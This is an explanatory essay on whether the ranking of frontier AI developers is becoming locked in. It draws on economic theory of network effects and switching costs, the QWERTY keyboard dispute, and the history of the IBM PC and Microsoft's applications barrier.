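# Windows of opportunity and lock-in in the competition among frontier AI developers

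## The question, from Apple in 1998 to the AI labs

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are the companies that train AI models at or near the best capability available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Analysts disagree about whether a firm that makes good decisions can still change its rank among these companies, or whether the ranking is becoming too fixed for late and slow firms to change. The debate is older than the AI industry and draws on two ideas from economics and business strategy. Lock-in occurs when buyers stay with a product or standard although a better one exists, because the expense and trouble of switching outweigh the improvement. A window of opportunity is a limited period in which a change in technology, demand or law lets a firm gain a position it could not gain before or after.

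Both ideas appear in a short conversation from the summer of 1998 between Richard Rumelt, a professor of strategy at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple. Jobs had returned the previous September, when Apple was two months from bankruptcy, and had rescued it largely through cuts, such as reducing fifteen desktop models to one. Apple still held less than 4 percent of the personal-computer market, according to a passage from Rumelt's book reproduced in Commoncog's *Jobs's Second Act at Apple*. In a McKinsey Quarterly interview, *Strategy’s strategist*, Rumelt recalled congratulating Jobs on the turnaround, then telling him that Apple would always occupy a small niche because "network externalities" (now usually called network effects) protected the "Wintel" standard, the pairing of Microsoft's Windows with Intel's chips. He asked Jobs what his longer-term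 strategy was. Jobs neither accepted nor disputed the analysis, but smiled and said, "I am going to wait for the next big thing."

Rumelt's pessimism about Apple was ordinary at the time. Fortune's *Apple's next move misses the mark*, a column from the period when Apple bought Jobs's company NeXT, went further and held that the only sensible debate was how long Apple would take to die. (The columnist's investment firm had a large stake in Be, a company that Apple had considered buying instead.)

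Rumelt and Jobs could both be right. Rumelt had made a claim about shares of the personal-computer market, and Jobs answered with a remark about some other product that did not yet exist, so Apple's later success with the iPod and the iPhone does not prove Rumelt wrong. Rumelt also did not believe that market positions last for ever. In the mid-1990s he had interviewed 26 executives in electronics and telecommunications and asked how the leader in their field had got there. Most said that a window had opened and the leader was the first company to get through it successfully, though not always the first to try. When asked about their own strategies, the same executives talked about alliances and cost-cutting. The interviews are suggestive rather than strong evidence, because the executives were explaining winners after the fact, and such accounts leave out companies that tried to use a window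 and failed.

### The rival predictions

If the structure of a market is fixed, a leading firm should keep its share even while a rival sells a better product. If the leader also makes the best product, its steady share isn't evidence of lock-in. In *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, a survey of the economic theory, Farrell and Klemperer explain that when products are incompatible, switching costs and network effects can tie customers, and sometimes whole markets, to their early choices.

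If windows of opportunity open, the ranking of firms should change when the technology changes. In AI, it is hard to decide what counts as a change in technology. Developers release new models every few months, and the top of the rankings shifts with them. These shifts could be a series of small windows, or they could be ordinary competition within one technology, in which case the real test will come only when that technology is replaced.

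The economist W. Brian Arthur had combined the two predictions two years before Rumelt met Jobs. In *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business*, Arthur (1996) argued that in high technology, whatever gets ahead tends to get further ahead until it locks in the market. He added that "lock-in is not forever" because technology comes in waves, and a firm's hold on the market lasts only as long as the wave does. Managers in such industries therefore spend their time searching for what Arthur, too, called the Next Big Thing. On this account, the useful disagreement is about how long a wave lasts and whether the firm that won the last one starts the next with an advantage.

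A third possibility is that a window opens and then closes behind the winner. The rigid disk drive industry is a well-documented case. *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries* (Christensen, Suarez and Utterback, 1996) covers the industry from 1975 to 1990. All 17 firms active in 1976 had failed, left the business or been acquired by 1990. Another 124 firms entered in the meantime, and 100 of them failed. The number of active producers climbed past 50 in 1983 and then fell by about half in six years. The decline began as a dominant design emerged, meaning a set of features that nearly all makers ended up sharing. Firms that adopted its key elements were more than twice as likely to survive as firms that ignored it. Firms that entered just before the design settled did best. Pioneers that entered years earlier failed more often, as did latecomers, according to the summary in INFORMS's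 *Surviving in Fast-Changing Industries* (1999).

For any comparison with AI, it matters that the disk-drive window closed behind a group of firms that shared a design, rather than behind one company. It also matters that Christensen and colleagues expected a new technology to set off the same pattern of entry and failure again, and so did not claim that the window had closed for good.

Low prices and heavy losses among AI labs are weak evidence that the market will stay open, because one would also expect them in the years before a lock-in. Firms that expect to have power over their customers later will compete hard for them now, with introductory offers and price wars. Farrell and Klemperer call this "competition for the market" and observe that it can be fiercer than competition between compatible products.

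### The vocabulary of lock-in

A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) distinguishes direct network effects from indirect ones. Telephones have a direct effect because a telephone's value to a household depends on how many other households have one. Personal computers have an indirect effect. A buyer gains little directly from other owners, but more software becomes available for the machine as more people own it. Software is a complement to the computer, which means it makes the computer more valuable, as ink does for a printer. A product's installed base is the users and complements it already has. A games console with millions of owners and many games has a large installed base, while a new rival has neither owners nor games.

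A switching cost is what a buyer must spend or lose to change supplier. Someone who moves to another bank has to redirect their salary and every regular payment. They would have to do this even if the bank had no other customers, which is why economists distinguish switching costs from network effects. Large installed bases and high switching costs often occur together, but either can exist alone.

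A standard is a shared technical specification that lets products work together, like the shape of a wall plug. Firms may agree on a standard, or a dominant firm may impose one. A platform is a product that other firms build on and that connects them to users, such as a smartphone with its app store.

Buyers can weaken all of this by multihoming, or using several competing suppliers at once. This is common among companies that buy AI. The share using three or more model families has risen from 68 to 81 percent, according to *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026). *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI supply, notes that multihoming is easier with routing layers, software that sends each request to the customer's preferred model. It also warns that a product built around one model's particular features can still depend on that model's supplier,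 however many others are available.

Finally, strategists use "moat" to mean any lasting barrier that protects a firm's profits from rivals. A moat need not involve lock-in. The owner of the only hotel on a beach has a moat even if guests are free to leave, because they have nowhere else to stay.

### Four layers

The AI market is a stack of several markets. The bottom layer is chips, mainly the accelerators that train and run models, along with the equipment and packaging used to make them. Cloud companies fill data centres with these chips and rent out the computing capacity. At the model layer, developers sell raw model output through a programming interface. The product layer consists of finished assistants, such as ChatGPT, and agents, which carry out tasks such as writing software. Often one firm builds the model and another builds the product. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*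 (2025) analyses an arrangement in which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic supply models and separate "deployers" adapt them for end users. But these developers also sell their own products, so they compete with some of their customers.

Concentration differs greatly from layer to layer. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. United States agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

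| Layer | Market | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Machines for printing the most advanced chips | One firm (ASML), 100% | about 10,000 |
| Chips | Advanced packaging | One firm (TSMC), 90% | 8,100 |
| Chips | AI accelerators | One firm, about 86% | not calculated |
| Cloud | Rented computing infrastructure | Top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Model | Use of frontier models | Top firm, 19% | about 1,150 |

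Akimitsu concludes that public debate has focused on the least concentrated layer. The chip figures are hard to dispute, but the figure for models is much less reliable, as Akimitsu acknowledges, because it is based on usage at a single routing service, OpenRouter, in July 2026. People who use a routing service have already set themselves up to switch models, so their usage probably makes the market look more open than it is. Anthropic takes 55 percent of what enterprises spend on models through programming interfaces, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026). The square of 55 is 3,025, so when concentration is measured by spending, Anthropic's share alone puts the model layer far above the American threshold.

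So there may be no single answer for "the AI market". The chip market could be locked in while the model market stays open, or models could become interchangeable while a few products keep their users. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) takes roughly the second view. It matches each AI layer to a counterpart in the PC industry and compares the software that runs agents to the operating system, the layer with the best prospects for profit and lock-in. This is an analogy, and the paper makes its forecast conditional on shared interfaces that have not yet stabilised.

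The layers are not entirely separate, however. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that several competing models may all rely on the same cloud provider or chip supplier, so a variety of models can coexist with dependence on a single company. Google, the clearest example of a firm that spans the layers, designs its own chips, runs a cloud, trains models and reaches users through search and smartphones.

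### The developers at the end of 2026

Most lists of the leading developers begin with Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Commentators who agree that the field has narrowed disagree about who is left. On 26 November 2026, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later, Pejic called it a two-horse race between Anthropic and Google, arguing that access to capital is a major moat and that OpenAI now has less of it.

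Meta complicates both versions. In October it released Muse Wonder, which *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) describes as Meta's first frontier model. Three days later it published an open-weight model, whose trained parameters any company can download and run. SpaceX owns Grok, another American contender. Microsoft and Amazon matter mainly as cloud companies and rely heavily on other firms' models.

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Tencent are among the best known, but China has no equivalent of the American trio. Many of the Chinese developers' models are open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models worldwide trail the best closed ones by about four months.

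The order depends on what one counts. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported the rankings for the week to 22 November from Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers. Google models took the top three places, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder, and Anthropic's newest model came seventh. The highest Chinese entry, from Moonshot, came 22nd. These votes reflect taste more than ability. Only 24 points separated first place from seventh, which on the usual scale for such ratings means that voters would choose the leader over the seventh-placed model about 53 times in 100. When buyers see products as this close, a stable market share cannot show that anyone is locked in, because few buyers have much reason to leave.

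### Why the timing matters to labs and regulators

The answer matters to investors, but a lab's view of it also affects how the lab behaves. SKEMA's *What if OpenAI Shaped AI… but Never Claimed the Throne?* recounts how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "code red" in December 2025 under pressure from rivals. Staff turned to improving ChatGPT's speed and reliability, and OpenAI put off advertising, specialised agents and a personal assistant. This change in product priorities isn't evidence that anyone skipped a safety test, but it shows how quickly a perceived threat can redirect a lab. A developer that expects the window to close behind the winner has reason to fear that a month of extra testing could put it behind permanently, while one that expects another window would expect the same delay to cost it only some sales.

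Regulators who wait until a market has locked in must undo arrangements that thousands of buyers depend on, but those who act early may spend years restraining a leader that the next change in technology would have displaced anyway. Their options also depend on the layer of the industry. Akimitsu argues that antitrust law cannot reach the most concentrated parts of the chip supply chain, which are under foreign or state control, and that governments contest them with export controls and industrial policy instead.

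Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, considers the market's structure unsettled and advises governments against betting on one outcome. He describes four futures, which differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build one. The frontier labs earn enough profit to justify their valuations only in the future where models are distinct and capital costs are high, while the sellers of chips and computing capacity do well in all four. He thinks some policies make sense in every case, including requiring products to work together and reducing the cost of switching between clouds.

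## How network effects and standards lock a market in

Rumelt's warning to Jobs relied on a theory that economists had built over the previous fifteen years. Its simplest version comes from Arthur, who wanted to explain how a market of sensible buyers can settle on a single technology, even if it is not the better one. He circulated the argument in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

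### Arthur's model of adoption

Arthur assumes that two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order. Each buys whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it for good. Half the buyers, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. Both technologies improve as more people adopt them, because experience from use leads to better versions.

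| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| Type S | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already adopted each technology, and r and s are the benefit that each earlier adopter adds for a buyer of that type. The a and b terms are what the technologies would be worth with no other users. At the start, everyone follows their own taste. An S buyer abandons B once A is worth more to them, that is, when

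a_S + s·n_A > b_S + s·n_B

Moving the a and b terms to one side and dividing by s gives the lead that A needs:

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s

Suppose that S buyers prefer B by 10 and that each earlier adopter of a product adds 2 to its value for them. A lead of five adopters for A exactly cancels their preference, and with a lead of six the next S buyer chooses A. R buyers prefer A anyway, so from then on everyone buys A and every purchase lengthens the lead. By the same reasoning, once B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r, R buyers switch to B and everyone buys B from then on.

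The outcome depends on the order in which buyers arrive, which is a matter of chance. Suppose the same sixteen people, with the same tastes, arrive in different orders. Eight are R buyers, who prefer A, and eight are S buyers, who prefer B just as strongly. If six R buyers come first, A has its lead of six and the other ten buyers all choose it, so A ends with sixteen customers and B with none. If six S buyers come first, B gets all sixteen. If the types alternate, each technology gets eight.

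A technical note, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, treats A's lead as a gambler's winnings in a coin-tossing game that stops at a fixed gain or loss. With the numbers above, A starts with an even chance of winning. If the first three buyers are all type R, which happens one time in eight, its chance rises to three in four. The market takes 36 purchases on average to lock in, so a large market will usually do so while nearly all of its customers have yet to buy. A technology is more likely to win if its buyers prefer it more strongly. If R buyers preferred A by 20 instead of 10, B would need a lead of eleven to win them over, and A would win about 65 percent of the time.

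Markets don't lock in this way when a technology gets worse or more expensive with use. Hydroelectric power, for example, costs more as the good dam sites run out. Buyers then increasingly choose whichever technology has fewer users, and in Arthur's model the market ends up evenly split.

When returns rise with adoption, the worse technology can win. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, two economists who became the theory's main critics, works through one of Arthur's examples. The first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B, and so picks A. Everyone afterwards does the same, because A keeps improving while B has no users to improve it. But B would have improved faster, and with more than thirty adopters it would have been better than A.

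Lock-in also becomes more expensive to reverse as the lead grows. In the numerical case, getting the next S buyer to choose B would cost a government a little over 2 when A leads by six, and over 30 when A leads by twenty. Arthur concluded that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily move a market that has settled.

### The switching condition

Nobody in Arthur's model ever changes supplier, but a small extension covers customers who already own something. Call the established product I, for incumbent, and the newcomer E, for entrant. Let q be a product's stand-alone quality, meaning what it would be worth with no other users, let n be its installed base, and let s again be the benefit from each user. If the two products have the same price, a customer who stays gets q_I + s·n_I. A customer who moves gets q_E + s·n_E, less the switching cost, c. Moving is worthwhile when the second sum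 is larger, which rearranges to

q_E − q_I > s(n_I − n_E) + c

The switching condition is that the entrant's quality advantage must exceed the incumbent's advantage in network benefits plus the switching cost, c. With c at zero and B as the entrant, this is the comparison Arthur's S buyers make. If prices differ, a discount counts as extra quality, so an entrant that is 5 cheaper needs a quality advantage 5 smaller.

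To continue the example, suppose each user adds 2 to a product's value, the incumbent has six more users than the entrant, and a customer loses 3 by switching. The entrant must be better by more than 15 to win an existing customer. A first-time buyer has nothing to give up, so any advantage above 12 is enough. This is one reason entrants do better in growing markets.

The quality gap on the left shrinks when the incumbent copies the newcomer's improvements. It also effectively shrinks when buyers can't see the difference or have no use for it.

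The network term shrinks when the products become compatible. In the 1960s, Katz and Shapiro recall, Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframes run software written for IBM's. Honeywell's customers could then draw on IBM's installed base, so IBM's lead in users no longer mattered much to them. Treating s as constant is also a simplification. Katz and Shapiro assume that each additional user adds less than the one before, so an incumbent with ten million users may be hardly more attractive than an entrant with one million. The relevant base is often smaller than the published total, too. For example, a lawyer who exchanges drafts with thirty people cares mainly about what those thirty use.

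The switching cost, c, has several sources, which have different remedies. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) distinguishes learning costs from transaction costs. Someone who has learned two programs can return to the first at no cost, but someone who returns rented equipment to change supplier must pay the transaction cost again to switch back. Firms also create switching costs by contract, as airlines do with frequent-flyer schemes. An entrant can reduce c with an import tool or a familiar layout, or pay it on the customer's behalf.

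Switching costs are hard to measure because economists must infer them from behaviour. One study in Farrell and Klemperer's survey estimates the cost of changing banks in Norway at about 4 percent of the customer's loan. Another finds that American households act as if changing breakfast cereal cost them $3.43, more than the price of any brand. That figure presumably reflects a good deal of habit. Farrell and Klemperer also warn that such studies assume buyers ignore the future effects of their choices.

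Buyers who act alone may stay with an incumbent even when they would all gain by switching together. Suppose an entrant's product is better by 8, the incumbent's larger network is worth 12 to each customer, and the cost of switching is 3. No customer will switch alone, because the gain of 8 is less than the combined loss of 15. But if all of them switched together, they would take the network with them, and each would be better off by 5. Farrell and Klemperer use the term "collective switching costs" for how other people's earlier choices make it harder for a buyer to switch.

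### Expectations and compatibility

Buyers who would gain by switching together need a reason to expect the others to switch. Katz and Shapiro's 1985 model centres on such expectations. Buyers first form expectations about the size of each firm's network, and firms then decide how much to sell. The model includes only outcomes in which these expectations prove correct. All the products are equally good and cost the same to make, so any difference between the firms comes from what buyers expect.

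One firm can still end up with the whole market. Let M be the most that the keenest buyer would pay for the product if it had no network, and let v(y) be the extra value of belonging to a network of y people. In the model's units, M is also the number of people who would take the product for free if it had no network. Katz and Shapiro prove that k firms can split the market equally, with no sales for anyone else, if and only if v(M/k) ≥ M/k. For a single firm, the condition is v(M) ≥ M. If M is 10, for example, a network of ten people must be worth at least 10 to each of them. The leader then sells so much that its price minus the value of its network is zero or less. A rival that nobody expects to have users could match that only by giving its product away.

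The same market always has another possible outcome, in which every firm sells the same amount. Strong network effects therefore make a monopoly possible but not inevitable, and no one can predict from data on costs and tastes which outcome will occur. In some cases a monopolist would earn less than each of two competing firms, because buyers know that a sole seller will restrict sales and keep prices high, so they expect a smaller network and pay less to join it.

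Expectations can make lock-in worse or prevent it. If buyers trust a firm to produce the best product eventually, the firm may keep them as customers without ever producing it. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, uses Microsoft as an example. But Liebowitz and Margolis observe that if everyone in Arthur's example knew that option B would be better for a large group, and knew that the others knew it, they could all sensibly choose B from the start.

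In Katz and Shapiro's model, a firm with a large network or a strong reputation tends to resist compatibility, even when society would gain from it, because compatibility would share the firm's main advantage with rivals. Firms with small networks tend to want compatibility, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth to society. The outcome depends partly on how firms can make their products compatible. A common standard needs the agreement of every firm that joins, so the leader can refuse. A single firm can build an adapter, as Honeywell did, although the leader may be able to block it with patents or copyright.

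### Low prices for new customers, high prices for old ones

The basic model of switching costs in Farrell and Klemperer's survey has two identical firms, one customer and two periods. If serving the customer costs $50 in each period and changing firms costs the customer $20, the current supplier can charge just under $70 in the second period, because the rival would sell at $50. Both firms foresee this, so each is willing to cut its first-period price to $30 to win the customer. The customer pays about $100 over the two periods, which matches the cost of providing the service, so lock-in changes the timing of the payments but not the total.

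Farrell and Klemperer do not expect real markets to work so neatly. When a printer is cheap and its ink is expensive, people buy a better printer than they need and then print too little. Firms may also spend their future profits on wasteful marketing instead of passing them on as discounts. Klemperer reports that switching costs raise profits overall in most theoretical models, though he concedes there is little convincing empirical evidence either way.

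Switching costs alone don't usually give one firm the whole market. A firm that must charge everyone the same price has to choose between exploiting its existing customers and attracting new ones. The larger its customer base, the more it gains from a high price, but a high price leaves room for a newcomer to sell to people new to the market. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect, and it tends to make large market shares shrink and small ones grow. An entrant that needs many customers quickly still struggles, because it must persuade other firms' customers to switch despite the cost.

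### The QWERTY dispute

The standard example of lock-in is the layout of the English typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys on his machine to stop its typebars from jamming. Remington, the arms maker, took over manufacture in 1873. Its mechanics moved the R to the top row, which let salesmen impress customers by typing the brand name, TYPE WRITER, from that row alone.

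At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Some rival designs had no typebars to jam, and some of these used an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

David attributes the change to touch typing, which developed on Remington's QWERTY layout in the late 1880s. Offices wanted machines that typists already knew, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, so each choice of QWERTY made the next one more likely. Other manufacturers adopted the layout because they could rearrange their keys cheaply, whereas retraining typists was expensive.

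David's claim that QWERTY was an inferior keyboard relied on a separate comparison with the layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, had patented in the 1930s. US Navy experiments in the 1940s reportedly found that typists who switched to Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. David concluded from this evidence that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system".

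*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Their shorter account, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), examines the Navy report on retraining typists. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak became 75 percent faster (the Library of Congress (2023) gives about 74 percent), while 18 others who had further training on QWERTY gained 28 percent. But the report compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first four tests, instead of using only the first, cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost in half. The report also did not explain how the Navy had picked the typists. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and, according to a later researcher, ran the experiment himself.

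That researcher, Earle Strong, ran a more careful test in the 1950s for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, four hours a day, to type as fast on the new layout as they had on QWERTY. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill. The QWERTY group improved faster, and the agency kept QWERTY.

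Strong's test is good evidence that an employer should not retrain experienced typists. In terms of the switching condition, the gain in quality was smaller than the cost of switching. The test is weaker evidence about which layout beginners should have learned in 1890. On that question, Liebowitz and Margolis rely on newspaper reports of typing contests, in which users of other layouts often did well, and on later studies of hand movements, which give Dvorak an advantage of at most a few percentage points. Kay (2013) goes further in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, arguing that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, met their users' needs highly efficiently.

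Liebowitz and Margolis had a broader complaint about "path dependence", economists' term for early events shaping later outcomes. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they point out that it is everywhere and mostly harmless. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing. People also make choices they later regret, although nobody could have known better at the time. A bad outcome counts as a market failure only if it is remediable, meaning that there is, or was, a feasible way to recognise a better alternative and reach it.

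Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that remediable lock-in is common, because anyone who can see a better alternative has a chance to profit from it. The owner of a technology that will eventually be better can subsidise its first users and recover the money from later ones. Arthur's model excludes this possibility because nobody in it owns a technology or sets a price. Liebowitz and Margolis offer the video recorder as a counterexample. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling machines with the rival VHS format, which could record for four hours to Betamax's two, and within months VHS was ahead. But few households owned a recorder in 1977, so Sony's installed base was small and most buyers had no machine to replace. The case is evidence that a lead can be overturned in a young market, but it doesn't show that the same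 is true in a mature one.

The QWERTY story no longer supports the claim that a market rejected a far better keyboard. The mechanism David described still holds, because the dispute is mostly about how much better the rival keyboard was, not whether typists stay with the layout they know. Klemperer adds that, however good Dvorak's keyboard is, there was a chance in the nineteenth century that someone would invent a better layout, and nothing could have persuaded early typists to wait for it, so the market never properly tested whether waiting would have been worthwhile. He also thinks that Liebowitz and Margolis are probably in a minority in doubting that network effects matter much in general. Railways are a plainer case than typewriters. *Path Dependence*, an overview of the subject, explains that a railway gains from a track gauge when more of the lines it connects with use the same one.

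Whether lock-in harms society matters a great deal to a regulator, but much less to a company trying to enter the market. The switching condition is equally hard to meet whether the incumbent's product became the standard by accident or on merit. In 1998, for example, Apple would have found it just as hard to win users from Windows whether or not Windows was an efficient choice.

### When a market tips to one firm

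Economists say that a market "tips" when an early lead reinforces itself until one product has nearly the whole market. A market can tip to a standard without any single firm dominating it. Competing manufacturers all sold QWERTY typewriters, and Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi all adopted VHS. One company can take the market only if it controls the winning product and keeps its rivals' products incompatible with it.

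To lock a market in, network effects must also be strong relative to differences in taste. Arthur's threshold is the ratio between the two. If each type of buyer preferred its favourite by 100 instead of 10, the winner would need a lead of 51 instead of six, and the market would take about 2,600 purchases on average to settle instead of 36. A small market might never settle, and a new technology might arrive before a larger one did. Demand for variety therefore helps to keep several firms in business. Network benefits that level off also help, and Arthur noted that two technologies may then share the market.

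Finally, using several products at once must be expensive or difficult. Arthur's buyers have to choose one product, so every sale of A is a lost sale for B. If an S buyer could easily have both, they would use A to reach A's network and B for the things it does better. B would then only have to be worth its price, because buying it would not mean giving up A's network. Credit cards have well-documented network effects, yet many people carry more than one and most shops accept several. Many companies that buy AI also use several models. In the 1990s, running two operating systems was much harder for a PC owner, who had to buy and learn a second set of programs and often buy a second computer.

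## The personal computer as a test of lock-in

Personal computers meet the main conditions under which economists expect a market to tip. Most people buy a computer for the programs it runs, and a program written for one operating system (the software that manages the machine and lets other programs run) won't work on another without costly changes. Few owners want two systems. The market is also unusually well documented, because the US government sued Microsoft in 1998 and executives from across the industry testified about how the market worked.

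### IBM's machine and Microsoft's licence

In the late 1970s, small companies sold personal computers mainly to hobbyists and game players. Apple supplied its own operating system, while many other makers used CP/M, from Digital Research. Offices then began buying the Apple II to run the VisiCalc spreadsheet, which brought personal computers to IBM's corporate customers. IBM dominated the market for mainframes, the large computers that ran companies' accounts and records.

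*Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) describes how IBM saw its window of opportunity in personal computers closing. Apple had announced a business machine, and a new version of the CP/M operating system was on its way. If offices settled on either, even IBM's reputation might not persuade them to switch. IBM's senior managers gave a small group in Boca Raton, Florida, less than a year to design a computer. Some observers thought the company's usual methods would take two or three years. The group bought most of the parts from other firms, including the processor from Intel. It also published many of the machine's technical details so that outsiders could write programs and make accessories for it.

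IBM wanted CP/M as the operating system, but its owner feared that working with IBM would give away his secrets. IBM turned instead to Microsoft, which had 32 employees when IBM first called in July 1980. Microsoft bought a clone of CP/M to fill the order, and IBM sold the result as PC DOS. Microsoft kept the right to sell almost the same program to other manufacturers as MS-DOS, and had licensed it to more than 70 companies within a year of the IBM PC's launch in August 1981.

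The Boca Raton group officially forecast sales of just over 200,000, because its managers did not dare tell headquarters how large they thought the market was. IBM sold several million of the first models. By 1984 the PC division had revenues of more than $4 billion, which would have made it the world's third-largest computer company if it had been independent.

CP/M lost the market despite being the leading operating system in 1981. Most offices had not yet bought a computer, so its installed base was small compared with future sales, as Betamax's was in 1977. Publishers also expected IBM's machine to succeed, so they wrote programs for it, much as buyers in Katz and Shapiro's model join the network they expect to be large.

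### How IBM lost its own standard

Of the parts of the PC that IBM owned, the most important was the BIOS, a small program, stored on a chip, that connects the operating system to the hardware. Copyright protected IBM's code, but rivals could write different code that did the same job. Columbia Data Products began selling a compatible machine, or clone, in June 1982, and Compaq followed within a year. In 1984, Phoenix Technologies began licensing a compatible BIOS to other manufacturers, so they no longer had to write their own.

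Partial compatibility with the PC was worth little. To run faster, popular programs such as the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet sent instructions straight to the PC's hardware, so they did not work on computers that ran MS-DOS but had slightly different hardware. Texas Instruments sold one such computer, which earned good reviews but failed. The standard therefore became stricter even as more companies learned to meet it.

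The switching condition explains why this hurt IBM and helped Microsoft. A buyer could use the same programs and accessories on an IBM machine or a Compaq, so IBM had no advantage in network benefits and changing brands cost almost nothing. Compaq only had to be slightly better or cheaper. If IBM made three of every ten compatible computers, publishers would still write for the owners of all ten, and all ten would run Microsoft's operating system. Each clone sale took a customer from IBM but strengthened the standard and Microsoft's place in it. Intel gained in the same way as long as the clones used its processors.

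In 1986, Compaq beat IBM to market with a computer based on Intel's new 386 processor. IBM tried to regain control the following year with the PS/2, a redesigned computer whose proprietary expansion slots did not accept existing add-in cards. IBM also stopped selling its best-selling older model in the United States. Under the switching condition, IBM had become an entrant competing against the standard it had launched. The main benefit of the new design was easier access to data on mainframes, which few PC buyers yet wanted. In 1988, a group of clone makers, including Compaq and Hewlett-Packard, announced a rival design that accepted both old and new cards.

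Bresnahan and colleagues attribute IBM's decline to a conflict between its businesses. The PC division took risks, as its rivals did, and some of its products failed publicly, including a home computer called the PCjr. Mainframe managers feared for IBM's reputation for reliability, on which their own sales depended. The sales force resented PCs sold through shops such as Sears because it earned no commission on them. By early 1985, headquarters had ended the division's independence, after which the division's products came out later and cost more than competitors' products. Bresnahan and colleagues reject the common explanation that IBM was foolish to leave the operating system and the processor to outsiders. They think IBM had to use outside suppliers to enter in time, and that its openness attracted the software and accessories that made the PC a success.

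Both explanations are probably needed. IBM's use of bought-in parts explains how rivals could enter the market, and its internal conflict helps explain why it did not stay ahead of them. Bresnahan and colleagues believe that IBM could have held a dominant position in hardware like Intel's in processors, but they concede that it is extremely hard to say what would have happened if the division had stayed independent.

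### The applications barrier to entry

By the early 1990s, Microsoft and Intel controlled the personal computer standard. Microsoft had moved its customers from MS-DOS to Windows, which let people use a mouse instead of typing commands. When the government's antitrust case against Microsoft reached trial, the central question was why nobody could compete with the company.

In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact*, published in November 1999, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson described an obstacle to new operating systems that he called the "applications barrier to entry". Software is expensive to write and very cheap to copy, so a publisher wants as many potential buyers as it can reach. It writes first for the operating system with the most users, and buyers prefer the system with the most programs.

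Suppose that adapting a program to a second operating system costs its publisher $500,000, that each copy sold earns $50, and that one in a hundred of that system's users buys a copy. The publisher must sell 10,000 copies to recover its money, which requires a million users. BeOS, a small system that specialised in video and sound, had about 750,000. Under these assumptions, BeOS would never get the program, and without programs like it, BeOS would struggle to reach a million users.

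If many publishers moved to a new system together, users might follow and all of them could profit. But none wants to go first, and paying them all to move would cost the system's owner more than it could expect to earn. Jackson did note that the first word processor on a new system has all of that system's users to itself, which may be reason enough to write it. Once each category has one such program, however, later publishers lack that incentive, and buyers who want a choice stay away.

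Even Microsoft had to persuade publishers to write for Windows, and it spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year doing so. It also made sure that each new version could run programs written for earlier ones, so its own customers did not face the barrier when they upgraded.

Microsoft's share of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs was above 90 percent in every year of the decade before the findings, and at least 95 percent in the last couple of years. With Apple's computers included, it was still well above 80 percent. The US District Court gave these counts of the programs available:

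| Operating system | Applications | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | over 70,000 | at least 95% of Intel-compatible PCs |
| Mac OS | over 12,000 | sold only with Apple's own computers |
| OS/2 | about 2,500 | 10% of Intel-compatible PCs at its peak |
| BeOS | about 1,000 | about 750,000 users |

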